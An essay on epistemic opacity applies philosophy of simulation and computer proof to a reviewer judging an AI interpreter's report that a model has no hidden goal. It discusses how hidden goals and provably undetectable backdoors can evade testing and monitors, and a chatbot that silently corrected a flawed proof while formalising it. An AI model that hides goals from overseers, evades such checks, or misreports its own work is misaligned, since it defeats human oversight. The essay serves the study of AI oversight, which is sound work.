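# Relying on machine findings that no one can fully check: opaque instruments and AI reports about model goals

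## What an opaque instrument is, and what the reviewer is asked to believe

An opaque instrument is a device or method whose results people use even though nobody can fully follow how it produced them. Computer simulations are the standard example. Scientists first used them in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and now use them in fields from astrophysics and climate science to economics and medicine. Some mathematical proofs depend on computer work that no mathematician could repeat by hand, and the models that computers learn from data raise the same difficulty. Philosophers of science have argued, especially since Paul Humphreys's book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), about what this opacity is and whether anyone can be justified in believing the results of an opaque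 method. The question also arises when one AI system examines another and reports on the other's goals.

### The reviewer's case

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has to advise on whether a new AI model may go into use. She receives a report from an AI interpreter, an AI system that examines another AI model and reports on its inner workings, dispositions or goals. According to the report, the target model (the one under examination) has no hidden goal. The report comes with a test record. The interpreter's developers ran it on planted-goal models, which they had trained to have a known hidden goal, and on clean models, which had none. The interpreter flagged 80% of the planted-goal models, missing the other 20%, and falsely flagged 10% of the clean ones. No person has followed how it reached its verdict on the target model.

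Both systems in this case are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text by repeatedly calculating which piece should come next. People write the learning procedure but not the rules the model ends up following. Those rules come from the procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits what the developers are training it to do. When the finished model processes a text, it calculates intermediate numbers, called activations, which change from one text to the next while the weights stay the same. An AI interpreter may take the target model's activations as input, question the target model and process its replies, or do both. It then gives its finding in ordinary language.

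A goal claim is a statement that a target model does, or does not, tend to pursue a given outcome. For example, the claim that a model tends to steer its users towards one supplier covers what the model would do in situations nobody has tried, as well as the answers people have already seen. A goal claim need not imply that the model has wishes or experiences. The finding given to the reviewer, that the model has no hidden goal, is a negative goal claim. It is much broader than it sounds, because a single outcome that the model secretly pursues would make it false.

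### Humphreys's two definitions

In the 2004 book, Humphreys called the relation between the first and last states of a simulation opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gave the more general definition that later authors start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified.

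This kind of opacity is common and often harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most readers don't know how a printer binds books, but a curious reader could learn in an afternoon. Humphreys therefore added a stricter notion. A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. For humans, the relevant limits are time, memory and attention. He held that most simulations are essentially opaque to us because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

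Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, mentions coupled models of atmosphere and ocean that simulate 400 years of climate in thirty-minute steps. That is about seven million steps, each containing a great many separate calculations.

Two papers have since applied the notion to AI. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* discusses the claim that AI applications in wide scientific use are essentially opaque. Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) adds a deadline to the definition, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't follow the steps from input to output in time. The reviewer may well face both kinds of opacity. A longer deadline would help with Schliesser's kind, but no extension within a human life would remove essential opacity.

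### Steps of a justification

Humphreys left it unclear what the "relevant elements" are, and Beisbart shows that whether a simulation counts as opaque depends on how it is divided into elements. If the elements are a few large units, such as the state of the climate at the end of each decade, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

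Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose a solution. In their account, a process has epistemically relevant elements if it works as a justification, like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, rather than being a bare sequence of physical events. The relevant elements are the steps of that argument, which need not be strictly deductive.

Durán and Formanek then describe two ways a person can fail to know such steps. She may lack access to them, because the computer generates and discards them faster than she can take them in or because there are more than she can remember. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check each one against the rules. They take the idea of surveying from the philosophy of mathematics. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and a person can check it in a finite time, so how much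 is surveyable depends on the person.

Their final wording has a flaw. It makes a process opaque to a person who does not have access to *and* cannot survey all the steps, which read literally requires both failures. No program would then be opaque to someone with a complete printout, yet they say themselves that a person with full access will in most cases still be unable to check everything. The better reading is that either failure is enough. This matters to the reviewer because the interpreter's developers could send her a file with every activation from the run that produced her report, and she would then have access but be no closer to checking the verdict.

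Durán and Formanek's example of a transparent process is a program that only displays "hello world" on a screen. A programmer who writes it in machine code and knows the processor's logic circuits can justify every step. She does not have to trace each current through the hardware. If she already understands a half-adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, she may take its result as justified. A process can therefore be transparent to someone who summarises parts of it, as long as she understands those parts.

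To define essential opacity, they also have to say what "impossible" means. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which surveying a process is impossible if people cannot do it with finite time, space and mental capacities. They reject logical impossibility because the idea of a person checking a trillion steps contains no contradiction. They also avoid appealing to the essence of human beings, which would depend on a doctrine that philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. By the common-sense standard, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us.

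The reconstruction suits simulations better than it suits learned models. Scientists write down the equations of a simulation before they run it. Beisbart points out that checking the steps then shows that the outcome follows from those equations and the starting conditions, but not that the equations fit the real world. Nobody wrote equations for detecting hidden goals into the AI interpreter. Its additions and multiplications use weights that were set by training. The reviewer cannot check all of these steps, and even if she could, she would learn only that the computer had run the interpreter correctly, not whether the target model had a hidden goal.

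### What else opacity might be

Beisbart uses a thought experiment to reach a similar conclusion about simulations. Super-scientist Susan knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all, but she still lacks understanding. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and know all the values at the step before, without seeing which of them made it rise. She also cannot tell what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong.

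Beisbart therefore defines opacity more broadly. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One of his examples is the climate model HadCM3, which projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why in a modest sense, because they know the model's starting state and equations and have tested whether the program solves those equations well enough. To understand why, they would also have to be able to say how the figure would shift if they changed the treatment of clouds, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres. They could run the model again with different settings, but Beisbart replies that each run takes a lot of computing time, and that a method is opaque in his sense if people need that much computing time to understand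 it.

The AI interpreter does worse than HadCM3 on this account. The reviewer cannot say what difference in the target model would have changed "no hidden goal" to a warning, so she lacks understanding. She also lacks the modest knowledge climate scientists have, because no one can state the rules of inference the interpreter was meant to apply.

A different complaint about the usual definitions is that they invite a yes-or-no answer. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can lower it. His example is a pendulum of length L, swinging at an angle θ under gravity g:

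d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

The standard methods of solving equations on paper do not work on this one, so scientists have a computer approximate the answer. For small swings, however, sin θ is very nearly θ. An expert who makes the substitution gets a simpler equation, with the solution

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

where θ₀ is the angle at which the swing starts. Anyone with the mathematics can check that by hand, and San Pedro counts the new process as fully transparent. He considers the objection that it is no longer a computer simulation, and also the suspicion that the opacity has only moved into the expert's judgement.

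The substitution also makes the transparent process accurate over a narrower range than the opaque one. At a tenth of a radian, about six degrees, the substitution is off by less than 0.2%, but at one radian, about 57 degrees, it is off by almost 19%. A reviewer who accepts a simplified account of how an AI interpreter works would need to know where it stops being accurate, and for a learned model nobody has the equivalent of the sine function to compare it with.

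All these accounts measure opacity by what some person can or cannot do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that they are incomplete because some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a person's limits, does not change when those limits change, and so has another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws on his work when it treats essential opacity as different in kind from ordinary opacity, because it comes from a person's nature rather than her circumstances and affects everyone of the same nature alike. San Pedro regards it as a special case of ordinary opacity, the case in which no amount of learning would be enough. On either view, if the interpreter is essentially opaque to the reviewer, asking a cleverer colleague to read through the run will not solve the problem.

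According to Durán and Formanek, Julian Newman argues that simulations do not have to be opaque. He sees opacity as a symptom of modellers' failure to follow sound software engineering. On his view, a well-designed program consists of separate modules, so people can find and correct its errors module by module without retracing every calculation. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering produces opacity of its own. Designers practise what the computer scientists Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute call information hiding, which means deliberately concealing details that matter at a lower level of the machine but not at the level where the programmer works. As a result, the programmer cannot relate her program to what is physically happening in the computer.

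The reply shows that tidy software is still somewhat opaque, but not that the remaining opacity stops anyone from finding errors, which was Newman's concern. For ordinary software, he may have the stronger argument. His remedy is of limited use for an AI interpreter, because engineers can write clean, modular code to run the network but did not design what the network learned.

### Which kind of transparency is missing

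So far "the process" has meant several things. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates them into three levels, and a person may or may not see how a system works at each level.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take the system from input to output. Climate models can lose it when programmers join many smaller models and add "kludges", local fixes that keep the program running but have no basis in theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Errors in the code can go unnoticed for a long time. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found mistakes in standard cosmology software, previously unknown to their field, only when they compared the results of two packages. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including its hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays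 can flip single bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Deep neural networks, which include language models, are an example. Given a smaller network's weights and an image, a person could in principle trace each artificial neuron's response and predict how the network will classify the image. The person still would not know why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed, so Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. She adds that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and that people may know the first without knowing the second.

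Her examples are classifiers, but the same analysis fits the reviewer's interpreter. Its developers can read the code that runs it and keep a full record of the run, including the version of the weights, the input activations and the machine used. But they cannot supply the algorithm that the interpreter learned, the rule that leads from a pattern of activations in the target model to the words "no hidden goal". If they tell the reviewer that they know the algorithm, they can only mean the procedure used to train the interpreter.

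The other two levels are still worth asking about. A record of the run could show that someone had fed in activations from the wrong model, which would be reason enough to reject the report. Creel also sets aside opacity from secrecy, when a company withholds its code or data. This may also hinder a real reviewer, but the company can end it by handing over the material.

### An opaque instrument with an opaque object

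The target model is a learned network like the interpreter, and it lacks functional transparency for the same reason. If people could read its goals from its weights, they wouldn't need an AI interpreter. So both the instrument and the object it studies are opaque to the reviewer.

This is unusual even among opaque instruments. Climate scientists have measurements of the real climate, and the physics in their models has support from outside the simulation. In machine learning, some tools for explaining opaque systems are simple by design. Creel describes one, LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built to explain the decisions of other programs, such as medical diagnosis systems. LIME feeds a program varied inputs and fits a linear model to the program's behaviour near a single decision. The program stays opaque, but a doctor can read the linear model and see which symptoms weighed most.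 An AI interpreter uses a second opaque network in place of the linear model.

The effect is worst when something goes wrong. Suppose the target model has a hidden goal and the interpreter missed it. The interpreter may be faulty, or the target model may differ in some way from every model in the tests, and the reviewer cannot tell which by looking inside either system. She also has no list of the target model's real goals to check the report against, because the report was supposed to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later argument by Alvarado that opacity matters most when a person wants to know how a thing fails, and the reviewer is in that position from the start. The interpreter may offer fluent reasons for its verdict, but the same process produces those reasons, and reading them does not let her inspect it.

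### The sceptical argument

Durán and Formanek state the challenge that follows from essential opacity: if most computational processes are essentially opaque, it seems that nobody is justified in believing their results. For the reviewer's case the argument runs like this:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a process only if she can survey the steps that justify it.
2. No person can survey the steps by which the AI interpreter reached its verdict.
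3. So no person is justified in believing the verdict.

A reviewer who accepts the argument is left with the view of the target model she had before the report arrived. The argument does not show that the report is false or that the model has a hidden goal.

Disputes about the meaning of opacity do little to weaken the second premise. San Pedro's view that opacity comes in degrees would help only if someone could make the interpreter clear enough to follow, and nobody knows how. The engineering Newman proposes would make the surrounding code easier to read but leave the learned part as opaque as before.

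That leaves the first premise. It has some appeal because, as Durán and Formanek grant, knowing how a method works gives insight into its results. But accepting it would remove the justification for believing the results of almost any large simulation, and with it the reason for running one. Durán and Formanek compare the puzzle to an older one about mathematics. Mathematicians make claims about all the natural numbers, though they cannot check every number. They rely on methods such as proof by induction, which raises the question of what justifies those methods. Mathematicians kept their general theorems, but they had to explain what took the place of checking every case.

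Durán and Formanek reject the first premise. They hold that a person can be justified in believing a result because the process that produced it is reliable, a position they call computational reliabilism. The reviewer's own test record gives her another reason to doubt the premise. If only a survey can justify belief, her record is worthless, and would be even if the interpreter had flagged every planted-goal model and no clean ones, which is hard to accept. But anyone who gives up the premise must say what can take the place of a survey. The most direct candidate is a check on the finding itself that a person can carry out without following the process.

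## Checking the finding without following the process

Suppose an opaque program reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Finding those factors by trying one prime number after another takes 23 attempts, but checking them takes a single multiplication. The difference grows with larger numbers. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

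The program's opacity doesn't matter here, because multiplying the factors shows that they are right, whether the program found them by a brilliant method, a flawed one or luck. This is a problem for the sceptical argument, whose first premise is that a person may believe a result only if they can survey the steps of the process that produced it. A defender could amend the premise to require only that the person can survey *some* justification for the result, which the multiplication provides. The amended premise is more plausible, but it helps the reviewer only if her report also comes with something she can check.

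Now suppose the program reports that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is also true, but we can't check it by multiplying factors together. The obvious check is to divide 8,053 by every prime up to its square root, which takes 24 divisions. An example can serve as a certificate that something exists, meaning evidence that anyone can check quickly. No example can do this for a claim that something doesn't exist, such as the report that the target model has no hidden goal.

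Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests AI systems on unsolved mathematics problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Its *About FrontierMath* describes problems that ask for a precisely specified object, where a brute-force search is hopeless but a computer can verify an answer. Most new mathematics instead comes as written proofs, which are hard to verify.

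### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and argued that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that a smaller map would also need five colours, so the original map could not have been the smallest. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand.

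In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is one that mathematicians find convincing, can survey, and could in principle write out in a formal language. Appel and Haken's proof convinced most mathematicians, but nobody could survey it. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because they believed the machine had worked properly, a belief that rests on engineering and physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who calls the result a theorem must accept that mathematical knowledge can be partly empirical.

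Tymoczko illustrated the point with a community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. At first they follow his proofs, but eventually they accept results that none of them can follow, and "Simon says" becomes a legitimate step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. The appeal is respectable because there is evidence that computers do what their designers intend, and no mathematician can supply that evidence by proof.

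Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. On his view, a proof too long to survey is still a proof, and the computer only gives mathematicians a new way of checking it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in the same year that the empirical element was old, since anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also relies on the person who did it. Tyler Burge later denied that relying on a computer has to make the resulting knowledge empirical. All four disputed what kind of justification the mathematicians had, but none gave them a way to survey the computer's steps. Tymoczko himself did not urge mathematicians to give up the theorem.

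### The Kepler conjecture and proof checkers

Referees later tried to check such a proof anyway and could not finish. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof made up of about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they would not be able to certify it in future either, because they had run out of energy. The 99% was the referees' impression, and nobody had measured how often proofs of this kind turn out to be wrong.

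Hales then started a project called Flyspeck to remove the need for referees. His team rewrote the whole proof in a form that a computer could check line by line, and finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

The programs they used check formal proofs. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, describes these as proofs that reduce every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. A typical rule allows the line "B" once the proof contains the lines "A" and "if A then B". The checker compares the symbols and confirms that each new line follows by a permitted rule. It needs no information about who or what wrote the proof, or why the proof works, so it can be very small. HOL Light, one of the programs the Flyspeck team used, has a core of only a few hundred lines, all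 of which an expert can read.

Some things must still be taken on trust. The checker could contain a mistake, although experts have studied the best-known ones closely, and a second team can run the same proof through an independently written checker. The hardware could fail, but a chance fault is unlikely to recur on another machine. The theorem's formal statement is a harder problem, because rerunning the check doesn't show that it means what readers think it means. In Lean, the proof language that most current projects use, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is provable. Someone who read the minus sign in the ordinary way could misunderstand a theorem whose proof is correct. A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

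Tymoczko's point survives in a weaker form. When Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, they produced about 13 million lines of code, according to Quanta Magazine, and no one will read them all. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is at least a much better authority than Simon. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for one theorem, whereas a reader of a Lean proof trusts a checker that many people have examined and used on many other proofs. She also doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, however opaque it is.

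### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI has since published results both with and without machine-checked proofs, which provides a test of how much difference the checker makes. In August 2026 it published ten results by its Astra model on long-standing problems, all with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, only some of which came with a machine-checked proof. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

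By either estimate below, fewer than half of the results had been through the checker. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, a figure from OpenAI's own repository. The estimates may differ partly because they were made at different times, as OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, and partly because the sources counted different things.

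Readers of the manuscripts without Lean proofs are in the position of Hales's referees, but with hundreds of papers instead of one. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A proof checker would have rejected that step if someone had translated it faithfully. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but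 he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and is concerned about the unformalised proofs.

These numbers don't give an error rate for the unchecked papers. Three withdrawals in a day show how quickly someone found one mistake that affected three papers, and nobody has yet read most of the rest carefully. Papers approved by human referees also contain mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

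The manuscripts with Lean proofs are much safer, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that a Lean proof establishes the formal theorem and not the correctness of the written proof beside it. Their example is the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1) and treats both factors as nonnegative. When they asked the chatbot to turn the bad proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without saying so, and the Lean proof passed even though the written proof was still wrong.

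Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had announced the proof in September, with a Lean version, as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function by using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds in different ways. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

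This matters to a reader who wants to use the lemma in her own work, because no one has checked the lemma as the paper states it. A reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can read the formal statement and rely on the checker. The same gap has appeared since, in OpenAI's late-October claim to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still strong enough for the refutation.

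An AI interpreter's report may also contain a verdict and an explanation of it. A test that confirmed the verdict would not confirm the explanation.

### Which goal claims a reviewer can check

Nobody can formally prove a claim about a model's goals, because nobody has stated one formally. The reviewer can still test some of these claims by experiment, and how well this works depends on what the interpreter has committed to.

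A prediction about behaviour on a given input is the easiest to check. Suppose the interpreter reports that the target model favours one supplier, and predicts that it will recommend that supplier in response to a particular purchasing request even though a rival offers the same goods for less. The reviewer can submit the request and read the answer without access to the inside of either system. Because a language model's output is often partly random, she should submit the request many times. She should also swap the suppliers' names to see whether the recommendation follows the name. If the prediction fails, she has found an error in the report. If it succeeds, she knows how the model behaves on this request, but the behaviour may have another cause, such as a habit of recommending whichever company is better known.

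A claim about an internal change takes more work to test. The interpreter might report that a pattern in the target model's activations produces the preference, and that the model will stop favouring the supplier if engineers remove the pattern. Engineers with access to the model can run it with and without the pattern and compare the answers. They also have to show that the preference didn't disappear just because the change damaged the model. They could check that the model still handles other purchases well, and that it still favours the supplier when they remove an unrelated pattern instead. A successful test is better evidence than a successful prediction, because it connects the behaviour to something inside the model. But it covers only the inputs the engineers tried, and it doesn't show that the pattern represents a goal.

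If the interpreter reports only that the model has no hidden goal, the reviewer has no specific test to run, because the claim covers every goal the model might have and every situation in which a goal might show itself. A warning would have been easier to check, because the interpreter could have supplied an input on which the model acts on the goal, much as the factors 83 and 97 support the claim about 8,051. To check the negative claim, the reviewer would have to go through the situations themselves. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs that are only 100 pieces long.

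She could test a sample instead. Suppose she draws 3,000 situations at random from those she expects in use, and the model behaves well in all of them. If it misbehaved in one such situation in a thousand, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She would have fairly good evidence that misbehaviour is rarer than one in a thousand across the situations she sampled from. But a model that pursues a goal only after reading one unusual phrase would almost certainly pass.

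More ingenious testing also has limits. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient tester could find by querying it. A backdoor is a hidden response to specially altered inputs. The proof concerns deliberate planting, and ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden. But it means that no practical method of querying a model can be guaranteed to expose every hidden response.

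Some negative claims do have short certificates. The four-colour theorem is itself a negative claim, that no map needs five colours. The claim that 8,053 has no smaller factors except 1 also has a certificate, by a method that Vaughan Pratt published in 1975. The certificate consists of the factorisation 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61 and a suitable number g. The checker confirms that g raised to the power 8,052 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8,053, but does not when the exponent is 8,052 divided by 2, 3, 11 or 61. For very large primes, checking the certificate takes far less work than trying every possible divisor.

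These certificates exist because mathematicians have theorems that reduce a vast number of cases to a few. Nobody has such a theorem for the goals of a language model. Researchers have proved narrower claims about small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and proved, for example, that a network never gives a particular piece of advice for any input within a certain range. That claim is exact because the inputs and the advice are numbers, but there is no agreed way to express "the model does not tend to pursue a hidden outcome" in numbers. If someone proposed a formal version and proved it, the reviewer would still have to decide whether it captured what she meant by a goal.

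### When the report is the last check

Reports are easy to check when they suggest a test. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) defends opaque methods on this basis. He uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they support them. In his view, opacity does no harm if a network's output only guides scientists towards a hypothesis that they then justify by other means.

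One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, which narrowed the search to three geometric quantities. Mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples to their first version, corrected it and proved the result. The proof does not refer to the network, so a fault in the network could not undermine the theorem.

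In Duede's other case, geophysicists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory 0.583 on a standard measure of how well a forecast separates places with aftershocks from places without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scientists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three, previously thought irrelevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its own physics and its own success in prediction. But the theory is harder to separate from the network here than in the knot case. Agreement with the network's forecasts is evidence about aftershocks only if those forecasts are accurate, so the theory also needs to be tested directly against recorded earthquakes.

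Duede does not extend the defence to outputs that people treat as findings in their own right. He argues that the reasons for such a finding lie in the network's internal logic, and that opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them. Good performance on test cases gives some support, but he thinks it is usually less than scientific disciplines require. Durán and Formanek, as computational reliabilists, would dispute this part of his argument.

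Duede's defence works well when an AI interpreter issues a warning. If the interpreter reports that a model prefers one supplier, engineers can test for the preference, and their results will count whether the interpreter had good reasons or guessed. A clean report gives them no similar lead to test, so they will probably stop looking. If the network in the knot case had missed a connection, mathematicians would have gone without a theorem they might find later. The reviewer's interpreter missed 20% of the planted-goal models in its tests, and if a clean report ends the investigation, a model it misses goes into use.

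The reviewer could ask the interpreter which situations would be most likely to reveal a hidden goal if there were one, and have engineers test the target model in those. This is worth doing because any misbehaviour they find is real, whatever led them to it. If they find none, the result supports the claim that there is no hidden goal only to the extent that the interpreter picked the right situations. She cannot check that choice any better than she could check the interpreter's verdict, so the claim still depends on trusting the interpreter.

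## Whether a machine's report can be taken on trust

People believe many things without checking them. A woman who remembers locking her front door doesn't test her memory before believing it, and a tourist who asks a stranger for directions usually follows them without asking how well the stranger knows the town. If machine reports deserve the same trust, the reviewer may believe the interpreter's report that the target model has no hidden goal until she has reason to doubt it.

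### Burge's acceptance principle

Tyler Burge defended this kind of default in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his acceptance principle, a person is entitled to accept a message that she understands and that presents something as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a right to believe something without having reasons one could give for it. He calls such reasons a justification. A child whose mother tells him that whales are mammals is entitled to believe her, even though he could not argue that she is a reliable source on whales.

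Burge compared relying on other people's word to relying on memory in reasoning. A mathematician on the fortieth line of a proof relies on her memory of the third, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of her premises. If it were, every long proof would depend on an empirical claim about someone's brain. Memory only keeps the earlier line available, with whatever justification it already had. Burge thought that other people's word can likewise carry a claim from one mind to another without adding a premise.

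His argument for the principle has two steps. First, a message that makes sense comes, on the face of it, from a rational source or something a rational source has shaped. Second, a rational source is, on the face of it, a source of truth, because reaching truths is part of what reason is for. Either step can fail in a particular case, since people lie and make mistakes, but Burge doesn't ask the listener to rule this out in advance. By contrast, philosophers who follow David Hume hold that we may believe other people only because experience has shown that people mostly tell the truth.

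Burge extended the principle to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that someone who understands a computer's result has the same default right to accept it. The computer need not have a mind, because people have built their own reasoning into it. He therefore denied that Appel and Haken's readers had to rely on empirical evidence about the machine.

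### The clerk and the manager

In 2014 Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms applied the idea to computer simulations. A simulation is a harder case than memory because it transforms what scientists put in, turning equations and measurements into a forecast that nobody had before. Barberousse and Vorms argue that scientists can still be entitled to rely on the computer. They focus on the part of the scientists' warrant that people can hardly make explicit, so they leave aside the formal tests engineers use to check a simulation.

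Barberousse and Vorms give the example of a store clerk who enters prices into a till and asks the customer for the total on the display. If he only wants to collect that amount, he needs to know nothing beyond what he can read on the till. Even if he wants to know the true sum of the prices he entered, they think he is plainly entitled to rely on the machine. The store manager, however, wants customers to pay for what is actually in their baskets, so she has to make sure the tills work properly, though she may in turn be entitled to rely on the company that supplies them.

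What a person may take for granted therefore depends on what she is trying to find out. Like the clerk, an assistant who files the interpreter's reports only has to copy the verdicts correctly. The reviewer, like the manager, needs the result itself to be right. If the target model has a hidden goal that the report missed, the reviewer's advice will be wrong even if it repeats the report accurately. The manager is in a better position because she can add up the prices in one basket on paper and compare her total with the receipt.

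### When there are reasons for doubt

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue against trusting simulations by default. In their view, trust must rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and a simulation without these is little better than speculation. They hold that scientific investigation has different norms from everyday life.

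In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) discusses Burge's comparison with memory. Programmers have to alter an equation and make practical compromises to run it on a computer, so the reasons for believing the original equation may not carry over to the program's output. The output needs its own assessment, and a simulation is therefore not a "transparent conveyer" of the theory that went into it.

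Alvarado also argues that scientists have held new instruments to a stricter standard than drivers hold one another. A driver with a green light is entitled to expect the cars on the other road to stop, even if she knows nothing about their drivers, unless she sees one of them speeding towards the junction. Alvarado accepts this about driving, but points out that scientists put Galileo's telescopes through many sceptical tests. If they accepted an opaque device merely because nothing had yet gone wrong, he argues, they would have no better grounds than people who worship an oracle.

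This is persuasive for new instruments, but it can't fully explain how science works. The scientists who tested the telescopes told others what they had found, and most of them took the scientists' word for it. The reviewer likewise takes the developers' word when she believes the figures they give for the interpreter's test record. Some default trust in people seems unavoidable, even for someone who insists on evidence about machines.

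The reviewer can leave that dispute open, because Burge's principle doesn't apply when there are stronger reasons against accepting a report. Her record shows that the interpreter missed one planted-goal model in five. A known failing doesn't always cancel an entitlement, since everyone knows that memory is fallible and still relies on it. But suppose a man discovers that he gets one name in five wrong. When he meets a woman again and the name Anna comes to mind, he may still believe that is her name, and he will probably be right. He can no longer believe it just because it came to mind, though. He has to consider how often he is wrong and whether this is the sort of name he forgets. The reviewer has to treat the interpreter's verdict in the same way. She could have kept her default right to trust it by not reading the test record, but a reviewer ought to read it.

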